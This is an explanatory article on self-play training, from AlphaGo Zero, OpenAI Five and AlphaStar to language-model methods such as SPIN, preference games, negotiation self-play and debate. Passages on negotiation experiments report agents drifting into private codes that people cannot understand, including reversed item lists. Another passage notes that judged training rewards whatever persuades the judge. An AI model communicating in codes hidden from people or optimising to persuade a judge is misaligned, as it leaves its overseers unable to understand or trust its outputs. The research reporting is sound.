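# Self-play in language-model training, and which lessons from Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II apply to it

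## How self-play worked in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Self-play trains a computer program by having it compete with current or earlier copies of itself. The program plays many games, and a training procedure then makes the choices that led to wins more likely. Between 2016 and 2019, programs trained wholly or partly this way beat the best human players of the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, and reached the highest rank in another video game, StarCraft II. Since 2024, researchers have also used self-play to train language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots and coding assistants. How much of the experience with games carries over to language depends a good deal on how the game programs learned.

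Self-play is much older than these successes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* lists earlier self-play programs for chess, checkers, backgammon, Scrabble and poker. Those programs needed people to pick out the important features of a position, and two early attempts at Go reached only weak amateur level. The plainest example of self-play is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in October 2017. It began with random moves and the rules of the game.

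A player's policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in a given situation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by making actions more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Go is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so the result of a game determines the reward for both players.

### One turn of the loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in the board and its recent history and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the search uses the network to simulate 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and counts how often it chose each move. Those counts become a second set of move probabilities, which usually lead to much stronger play than the network's original ones.

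Each turn of the loop starts with the best version so far playing 25,000 games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move. To vary the games, it picks each of the first 30 moves at random, weighted by how often the search tried each option, instead of always taking the top move. The search also adds random noise to the options throughout the game.

When a game ends, the program applies the rules of Go to determine who won, and scores the game +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. For every position, it stores the search probabilities (π) and the game's final result for the player to move (z).

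The update follows. The training procedure draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of the result and p its move probabilities. The first term is the error in the forecast. The second shrinks as p approaches the move probabilities from the search, and the third keeps the weights small so that the network does not just memorise its games. The network learns to approximate in one pass what previously took 1,600 simulations, so the next search starts from better guesses.

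The last step is to decide whether to replace the opponent. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version plays 400 games against the best version so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that version and plays both sides of the next batch of games. The threshold is above 50% so that a new version is unlikely to qualify by luck.

The opponent improves at the same pace as the learner because they are the same program. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game whatever it tries, so the results give almost no information about which of its moves were better. The results are just as uninformative for a champion who beats only beginners. Against an equal, a small improvement often changes the result. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of one training run, which show the program progressing without a curriculum designed by anyone. After three hours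 it grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do; after 19 hours it handled territory and the survival of groups of stones; after 70 hours it was conducting several connected fights at once.

The run took three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. This suggests that self-play had led to a different way of playing, not just a more accurate copy of human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more board games under the name AlphaZero.

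### Two video games, and how much people supplied

In Go, both players see the whole board, and a game lasts around 150 moves. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters compete on a map that each team sees only in part, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company OpenAI spent ten months training a program, OpenAI Five, to play it. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older opponents were meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which a program needs only a few tricks to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else.

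OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, but it relied heavily on human knowledge. Its developers used their familiarity with Dota 2 to design a reward that counted resources collected and characters killed as well as wins. The training procedure subtracted the other team's reward to keep the game zero-sum. OpenAI (2018) reported that an earlier program for one-against-one Dota trained about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning or losing, and reached semi-professional level, below the best version with the richer reward. OpenAI Five's item purchases followed hand-written scripts, and it could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

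Within those limits, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. The human side abandoned 3,140 of those games, which were counted as wins for OpenAI Five. Without them, its win rate is about 99%.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, relied on people far more directly. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. It then trained by reinforcement learning against a league, a stored population of past and specialised agents. This stage still used the human games. Training penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away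 from those of the network trained by imitation. For part of its training, it also earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of a player's first 20 buildings and units) taken from a human game.

Vinyals and colleagues give an example of why this was needed. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will handle aircraft badly when it first tries them. It will lose, so training will steer it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to take thousands of correct steps in a row, which random experimentation will almost never produce. The human games kept such strategies available. In October, DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players after 44 days of league training.

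### Three lessons from the games

This work showed that self-play finds strategies nobody specified but leaves weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Strategies can also beat one another in a circle, so a program may defeat its predecessors without becoming better overall.

Go has the best-documented cases of play that nobody specified. One is the 3-3 invasion, where a player places a stone deep in a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. The textbook continuation secures the corner but gives the opponent so much strength outside it that players had long thought the invasion unsuitable for the opening. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes how AlphaGo invaded early and left out several of the usual exchanges, which kept most of the corner territory and gave the opponent less outside strength. At least one professional soon tried the idea in an official game. Another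 professional, Kim Jiseok, won a tournament game with AlphaGo's new line in a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword.

The version of AlphaGo in those examples had started from human games, so its play can't be attributed to self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero is clearer evidence because it learned without human games. It discovered the 3-3 invasion on its own, played it more than any other corner sequence about 47 hours into training, and later switched to a variation. By the end of training, it favoured previously unknown corner sequences.

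Professional Go players changed their openings after strong Go programs reached the public in 2017. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, comparing the first eight moves in each corner. One pattern that had almost never appeared before 2017 became the most common, and its share rose to 18.7%. Openings also became less varied, as the combined share of the four most popular patterns climbed from 8–13%, where it had been for years, to as much as 37%. These results show that players found the new moves worth copying, but not how much self-play contributed, because the study measured the influence of Go programs in general, however they were trained.

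The clearest example in Dota 2 of a skill learned without being specified is a minor one called creep blocking, which means standing in the way of one's own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow their advance. OpenAI had first taught the skill to its one-against-one program with a special reward. Then a team member left a two-against-two version training over a holiday without that reward, and it learned creep blocking anyway. Human players already knew the trick. OpenAI Five did depart from the human style of the time by giving early money and experience to support heroes, who normally wait their turn, but Berner and colleagues caution that the hand-made reward probably influenced how the program played.

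Self-play's weaknesses, like its strengths, come from training a program only against opponents that its own training produces. If none of them tries a certain strategy, the program doesn't learn to answer it. OpenAI saw this when a test player began consistently beating its one-against-one Dota 2 program. The team then varied the characters' speed, health and other properties more widely in training, and the test player started to lose. Even so, when OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public, it wrote that it had known the one-against-one program would be vulnerable to clever strategies and could not say how far this was true of OpenAI Five. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

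A program can rank highly and still have such weaknesses. AlphaStar played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly. Researchers have since trained opponents that reliably beat superhuman Go programs.

Strategies are non-transitive when they beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. Suppose a self-play program starts by always playing rock, and each new version is trained to play the best response to the previous one, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it. The second version plays paper. It wins every game against the first and would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test. The third version plays scissors, and the fourth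 plays rock. Each new version has won every game against its predecessor, but the fourth plays the same strategy as the first.

A player can escape the circle by choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium. A policy's exploitability is how much more an opponent playing the best response can win against it than against equilibrium play. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a player who always chooses rock loses 1 point a game to an opponent who always chooses paper. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a game to the same opponent. The equilibrium player loses nothing on average to any opponent. Self-play is guaranteed to approach such an equilibrium only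 under certain conditions.

Real games differ in how much of this circularity they contain. Silver and colleagues saw AlphaGo Zero improve smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led them to expect. StarCraft II has many strategies that beat one another in circles, and a program that plays only its latest self can cycle through them indefinitely. Vinyals and colleagues built their league largely to prevent this.

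### From games to language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together, these determine the probability of each whole response, and those response probabilities are the model's policy in the sense used for games.

Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. This teaches it grammar, facts and programming languages, but the resulting model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

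*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used form of this last stage. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two answers out of eight are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the model shifts towards the correct ones. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, like the beginner among champions. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model's probabilities, so that it does not lose what it learned earlier.

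AlphaStar's training was closer to a language model's than that of the other two game programs. It too imitated people first, then improved by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from what it had imitated. Ordinary language-model training has no real equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's start from random moves, because it begins with an enormous body of human writing.

Self-play appeals to language-model developers largely because training material is limited. Good human text is finite, and a fixed set of practice problems stops being useful once the model can solve them all. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on environments, the interactive tasks in which models train. A model that acted as its own opponent could, in principle, keep raising the difficulty without new human-made material, as AlphaGo Zero did.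 But Liu and colleagues note that self-play on large models is often unstable, and that a language model should improve across open-ended problems, whereas a game program has only one task to master. They add that a model with no outside material has trouble posing challenges beyond its own knowledge and may amplify its own errors.

Researchers have brought self-play into language-model training in four main ways. They fine-tune a model to favour example answers over those its previous version wrote. They have one copy of a model, the proposer, write problems that another copy, the solver, tries to answer. They have copies play word, card and board games against each other in text, where the rules determine the winner, much as in Go. And they train copies to debate opposite sides of a question, with a person or another model judging which side made the better case.

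## Which language tasks meet the conditions self-play relied on in games

Go suited self-play because its rules are fixed, a program can apply them without help, and every game has a clear winner. It also has two players with directly opposed interests, and games take little compute to simulate. Few language tasks have all of these properties. For example, a conversation between a customer and a support agent has no score, both people want the problem solved, and nobody can run it a million times to see which reply works best.

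When fixed rules decide the winner and games take little compute, the learner gets plenty of accurate feedback. If the rules don't decide the winner, a person or another model has to judge the result, and training then favours whatever persuades the judge. If games take more compute, the learner gets less practice. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on short text games for 400 steps of 128 samples each, or about 51,000 samples of play. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, roughly a hundred times as many. Having two players with opposed interests matters for a separate, mathematical reason.

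### What the guarantee covers

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock counts double. The table shows one player's points, and the opponent's are the same with the sign reversed.

| Player's choice | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against rock, the player's average result is ½ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0. Against paper it is −¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0, and against scissors ¼ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0. Since the player breaks even against each choice, an opponent who knows these probabilities still can't do better than break even on average, even by mixing choices.

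This is a minimax strategy, which secures the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one for each side, and together the two form a Nash equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that self-play can in principle solve any such game, given a suitable procedure and enough computing power and memory. If the game favours neither side, the resulting player will not lose on average to any opponent.

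A strategy that avoids losing doesn't necessarily win as much as possible. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium player in the table breaks even, while a player who always plays paper wins a point every round. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, made the same point about poker in a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. Equilibrium play protects a poker program against every opponent, but it wins less money from weak players than a strategy that exploits their mistakes.

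Self-play may also fail to reach the equilibrium, since its versions can cycle from rock to paper to scissors. Even a player who picked one of those versions at random would lose, on average, a third of a point per game to someone who always played rock. Some procedures are proven to approach the equilibrium. One is regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more than the player's actual choices in earlier rounds. The proof applies to the average of the strategies used over all rounds, so the latest strategy may still be easy to beat.

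*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that uses regret matching and plays the board game Diplomacy. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% of the available points against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. The researchers then trained other programs solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, and the best of them won 90.5% of its games. When DORA searched for additional moves during play, that figure fell only to 85.8%. So a program can be superhuman at a two-player zero-sum game and still lose most of its games to an opponent trained to beat it.

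### When interests overlap

In the Ultimatum game, one player divides a sum of money and offers the other a share. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player would accept any amount above zero, so the first should offer as little as possible, as the economist Polachek explains. People usually offer 40–50%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026).

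Suppose the sum is $10. In one equilibrium, the first player offers $1 and the second refuses anything less. In another, the first offers $4 and the second refuses anything less. Both are equilibria because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But if a player from the first equilibrium offers $1 to a player from the second, both get nothing. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy from one equilibrium is just as safe against a strategy from another. Two copies of a language model could therefore learn to bargain perfectly with each other and still fail with people who expect a different split.

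Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Scores still add up to a fixed total, but players need temporary allies to make progress. Everyone submits orders at the same time, and one unit can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly. Researchers often use a version without messages, in which allies must coordinate through their moves alone.

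DORA learned the seven-player game without any human data. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the points. A single DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games, scored 11.0%, while a single SearchBot playing six DORAs scored only 1.1%. The team also trained a second DORA from a different random start. When one version played six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered. Bakhtin and colleagues think that each training run settled on its own conventions, such as which of two allied units attacks and which supports. Either convention works if all the players follow it, but a player who follows a different one from the rest does badly.

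The 2022 paper kept human conventions in the training. Its program, Diplodocus, chose its policy π to maximise

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here u is the expected game score and τ is a network trained to imitate human players. D measures how far the program's move probabilities are from that network's, and λ sets how heavily the difference is penalized. AlphaStar also used a KL penalty, mainly to help it explore, but this one was meant to help the program coordinate with people. During training, λ varied between simulated players, so some kept close to human habits and others mostly pursued points. Diplodocus itself used a low λ, which let it look for good replies to humanlike play without having to copy it.

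Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. The researchers also found that self-play moves a policy away from human conventions even when it starts from a network that imitates people. The same could happen to language models, which all start from human writing.

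### When the players can change the language

Language is a set of conventions. As the Diplodocus team points out, programs that learned a cooperative game from scratch and could exchange free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English. The game's reward would not favour English over any other code that both players understood.

If two copies of a model both start using "ball" to mean "hat" in a negotiation, they can reach the same deals as before and earn the same reward, even though people would misunderstand them. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) describes two experiments from 2017 that ran into this problem. Kottur and colleagues trained agents to communicate through self-play, and the agents invented codes that people could not interpret. Lewis and colleagues started with networks trained on human negotiations,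 but self-play gradually made their language unintelligible to people. They limited the drift by alternating self-play with more training on human dialogues.

Those networks were far smaller than today's language models and were trained on much less text. Liao and colleagues tried Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues had used, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results were better than one would expect from the earlier work.

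### A test in negotiation

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to itself, up to a total of 10 points. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up exactly to the items available, each player gets the value of its share, and otherwise both get zero.

Liao and colleagues created three versions of the game by changing the reward. In the cooperative version, each player received the sum of both scores. In the semi-competitive version, each received its own score. In the strictly competitive version, each received its own score minus the other's, which made the game zero-sum.

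Two copies of the model played 500 games per round. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model to imitate them and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. They also paid people recruited online to play with the cooperative and semi-competitive models, and collected 1,175 games.

| Version and partner | Average score before self-play | Best average score after self-play |
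|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |

In the semi-competitive and cooperative versions, self-play improved results with people even though no theorem guaranteed that it would. The language also stayed usable. GPT-4, a stronger model, checked the messages for false statements about an item's value, impossible proposals and contradictions. The share of messages with such faults fell from 27% to 6% in semi-competitive games and from 24% to 4% in cooperative ones.

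Most of the gain, however, came from reaching valid deals more often. Before training, two copies of GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal in only 6.8% of games. After training, they did so in 96.4% of semi-competitive games and 91% of cooperative ones. In semi-competitive games with people, scores rose over the rounds of training, but this trend disappeared among games that ended in a deal. The model had learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but there was little sign that it had become a better negotiator. In about half of its semi-competitive games with people, one side could have done better without making the other worse off.

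That limits what the experiment can show about newer models. Without self-play, GPT-4 scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive version and 8.8 in the cooperative one, so it had much less to gain from learning the rules. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds may also have been too few for private conventions to develop. Cooperative scores with people began to fall before the tenth round.

The strictly competitive version had the worst results, although it was the only one that the minimax guarantee covers. The model became better at reaching deals with its copy but did not improve against GPT-4. In early tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal. The model had started listing the items its opponent should receive instead of the ones it wanted. When both copies did this, their lists were still compatible, so the reversed lists were in effect a private code. Liao and colleagues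 attribute this to a shortage of successful games to imitate, which allowed a strange strategy that happened to work to take over. They conclude that the starting model needs a reasonable chance of succeeding in the intended way. Two other models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored too rarely to improve even in the first round.

Perfect training would not have produced a good negotiator in this version either, because a player can secure the minimax guarantee without bargaining. A player who always claims every item can never lose. Usually the two players' claims conflict and both get zero, and if the opponent happens to claim nothing, the player gets everything.

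### How far researchers expect self-play to go

Brown, who also worked on both Diplomacy papers, says many people see self-play as the next and perhaps last step to superintelligence, because language models have followed AlphaGo's path so far. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then used a large amount of computation to choose each move, and then learned through self-play. Language models first learned from human text and now reason at length before they answer.

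Brown thinks self-play's success in games will be harder to repeat with language models. Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy may not be useful, and he expects "really weird behavior" from the same kind of self-play in mathematics. In the Latent Space interview, he imagined one model setting difficult questions for another. The first could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model but teaches it little of interest. Brown regards the choice of reward as the open question. *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), a student's notes on a lecture he gave at Berkeley that October, records him saying that people's intuitions about self-play come too much from Go and chess. The notes also record his suggestion that the real goal may be the best response to a population, which means doing as well as possible against the players one will actually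 meet. Diplodocus was an attempt at this.

Brown also doubts that language models should give up human data. In a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said that removing human games improved results in Go but did not work well in StarCraft. He said that learning everything from scratch might be possible in theory, but he does not think it is the right path for the foreseeable future.

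Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, gave a different reason for doubt on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Self-play had interested him because it needs only computing power, a major advantage if data is the main bottleneck. But he now considers its traditional form "too narrow", since competition between agents mainly teaches negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills. He thinks the idea has survived in related methods, such as debate and models that look for mistakes in another model's work. He also suggested that competition could make agents more varied, because an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try something else. In *SPIRAL*, training on three simple games raised models' average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, by up to 10.5 percentage points, which counts against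 the claim that self-play is too narrow.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, are more optimistic. They argue that training on problems prepared by people cannot scale indefinitely and mostly teaches a model to repeat and refine what human developers have done. They trained one model to plant bugs in real software and repair them, using tests to check the repairs. Its scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two software-repair benchmarks, and it stayed ahead of a model trained on human-prepared problems.

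Even so, Wei and colleagues reject the idea that a model can teach itself everything with no outside material. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language but would never learn what real software projects contain, because most of that does not follow from Python's rules. Their optimism therefore depends on a large supply of existing code, most of it written by people. Like Brown, they expect self-play to need human work, but they are more confident about how far it can go with that work.

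### The four uses compared

Of the four ways of using self-play with language models, only two-player, zero-sum text games can meet all five conditions. When a model learns to prefer example answers to its own earlier ones, the method assumes that the example is better, and nothing checks this. Debaters have opposed interests, but a judge has to decide which of them wins.

A proposer and solver need a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, to get an exact result. Their interests are also only partly opposed. In Wei and colleagues' system, the model gets the highest reward for planting a bug when its repair attempts rarely succeed, but it is penalized if they all fail.

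| Use | Fixed rules | Exact winner | Two players | Opposed interests | Cheap simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring example answers to earlier ones | Yes | No, the example counts as better by assumption | Yes, the current and previous versions | Partly, since the previous version has stopped learning | Yes |
| Proposer and solver | Yes for code, less often elsewhere | Only with a verifier | Yes | Partly | Depends on how long checking takes |
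| Word, card and board games | Yes | Yes | In some games | In zero-sum games | Mostly, though each move requires written text |
| Debate | Only for the format | No, a judge decides | Yes | Yes | Only if a model is the judge |

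## Fine-tuning a model against its own earlier answers

Developers often have prompts with good example answers but no way to score new answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers more likely, but repeating it on the same examples soon stops helping. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to get more out of the examples by training each version of a model against the previous version's answers. They called the method self-play fine-tuning (SPIN).

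### One round of SPIN

In each round, the current model answers every prompt in the example set, so each prompt has two answers, one from the examples and one from the model. A copy of the model learns from these pairs to favour the example answer. The trained copy then replaces the old model and writes new answers for the next round.

The training procedure reduces the quantity

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) − λ log(p_new(y′) / p_old(y′))

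Here y is the example answer and y′ is the old model's answer. The probabilities that the old and new models give to an answer are p_old and p_new. The margin m grows when the new model makes the example more likely or the old answer less likely. A smaller scale λ lets the model change more in a round.

Suppose λ is 1, and the old model gives the example a probability of 0.1 and its own answer 0.3. Before training, the new model is identical to the old one, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then raises the example's probability to 0.2 and lowers the old answer's to 0.15. The ratios become 2 and ½, the margin becomes log 4, and the loss falls to log(1 + ¼), or 0.223. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss still depends only on the ratios.

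If the new model again doubled one probability and halved the other, the loss would fall only to 0.061. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic formula because it levels off in this way. If the loss were just the difference between the two terms, the model could lower it without limit by pushing the probability of its old answers towards zero.

Like supervised fine-tuning, SPIN raises the probability of the example answers, but it also lowers the probability of the answers the model currently writes. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how people in Southampton commute. The starting model gave exact percentages that it had probably invented. The example answer described the options in general terms, with a caveat about having no current data, and after one round of SPIN the model gave a similar answer.

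SPIN was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on the same example set. Over four rounds with 50,000 prompts, the model's average on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more passes of supervised fine-tuning over the full example set added less than one point to the leaderboard average. Training longer within the first round also failed to match the second round's results, so it mattered that the model generated new answers for the second round.

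These scores are now of historical interest, since the model is small and old by today's standards. The way the gains shrank is still informative. The model gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, and about one point in the last two combined.

### Why SPIN stops at its examples

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a program can win with a move no human would play. SPIN, by contrast, always counts the example answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better.

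Suppose that, for some prompt, 80% of good example answers take form A and 20% take form B, while the model writes A only 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the next version's probabilities are proportional to

p_old(y) × (p_example(y) / p_old(y))^(1/λ)

With λ = 2, the model writes A 50% of the time after one round, 67% after two and 74% after three, and then gradually approaches 80%. At 80%, any given answer is as likely to be the example as the model's own answer, so the pushes towards and away from it cancel and training stops changing the model. If the model reached 90%, the next round would pull it back to 86%, even if A were the better answer and always writing it would improve on the examples.

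Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and suggest that a target that changes during training might lift it. They describe the target as human data, but their experiment used examples from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Their model was therefore learning to match a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't measure how close SPIN brings a model to human writing.

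Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, explain the ceiling by relating SPIN to adversarial imitation learning, an older technique in which one learner scores behaviour and tries to give an expert high scores and an imitator low ones. The imitator changes its behaviour to raise its score, until the scorer can't tell the two apart. SPIN does both jobs with one network, because the log ratio of new to old probability serves as the score. Supervised fine-tuning's loss is also lowest when the model's answers are distributed like the examples, so SPIN is a different way of pursuing the same goal.

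Li and colleagues conclude that existing self-play algorithms cannot improve language models without limit, because whatever the algorithms imitate limits the improvement. Their argument covers methods that imitate examples or a judge's preferences, but not text games whose rules decide the winner or problems whose answers a verifier can check.

Later variants mostly try to make the training steadier. Li and colleagues found that SPIN's updates were very large at first and then shrank almost to nothing. Their version, SPIF, gives the scores fixed targets, one for examples and one for the model's answers, so the model gains nothing by pushing a score past its target. They compared SPIF over three rounds with SPIN and with SPACE, another variant designed to be more stable. The table gives each model's average on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

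| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

The original SPIN is level with plain supervised fine-tuning on all three models. The newer variants do better, but by less than two points.

A judge can score the answers, so that the example answer doesn't always count as the better one. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tried both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In each of three rounds, GPT-4o supplied one answer to each prompt and the model supplied five. When GPT-4o's answer always counted as the better one, the trained model won 35.2% of comparisons with GPT-4o, after an adjustment for answer length. When GPT-4o scored all six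 answers and the scores decided which ones to favour, the trained model won 43.9%.

The evidence for the judge is weaker than that gap suggests. Without the length adjustment, both rules scored about 42%. Tsai and colleagues ran each version once, and GPT-4o supplied the examples, did the scoring during training and judged the final test.

### Making the judge's preference the prize

Most training on human preferences starts with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to give each answer a score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

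In a preference game, two players answer the same prompt, and a judge compares the answers without scoring them. Each player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Because the two probabilities add up to 100%, the game is in effect zero-sum, and by von Neumann's theorem there is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. This guarantee covers which answers the judge prefers, not whether they are correct, so its value depends on the quality of the judge.

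Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set out to find that policy. They first train a preference model, which reads two answers side by side and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. The language model then trains to win against an opponent, with a KL penalty for straying from its starting point. Pure self-play would use the latest version as the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the latest version and the starting model, whose answer probabilities are proportional to

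p_latest(y)^(1−β) × p_start(y)^β

With β = 0 the opponent is the latest version, and with β = 1 it is the starting model.

Munos and colleagues prove that with the blend used in Nash-MD, the latest version of the model itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. For many other self-play procedures, including the regret matching used in Diplomacy, proofs of convergence cover only the average of all the versions. Playing that average would mean keeping dozens of large language models, which would take a lot of storage. The Nash-MD proof assumes that the procedure can set the probability of every answer separately, which no neural network does.

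Munos and colleagues also tried several opponents on a summarisation task, using PaLM 2, a large Google model, to judge the results. The model trained against a blend with β = 0.125 beat the pure self-play model in 59% of comparisons. The model trained only against the fixed starting model beat the pure self-play model in just 21%. It even did slightly worse against the starting model itself, winning 94% of comparisons, while the self-play model won 98%. Pure self-play did about as well as ordinary reward-model training, but they warn that their setup doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two.

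*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler method. It proves that, because the game is symmetric, one model playing itself is enough, with no second network to train. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the model writes five answers and the judge prefers one of them to three of the other four, that answer earns 0.75. The standard rises as the model improves, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. When the model writes the winning kind of answer more often, those answers are increasingly compared with equally good ones, and their reward drifts towards one half.

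The experiments used simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, rather than language. When a single score could explain the preferences, the method usually learned at least as fast as one with a reward model. When the experimenters flipped some of the judge's verdicts at random, the reward-model method did better on some tasks, because fitting one score to many comparisons averages out the errors.

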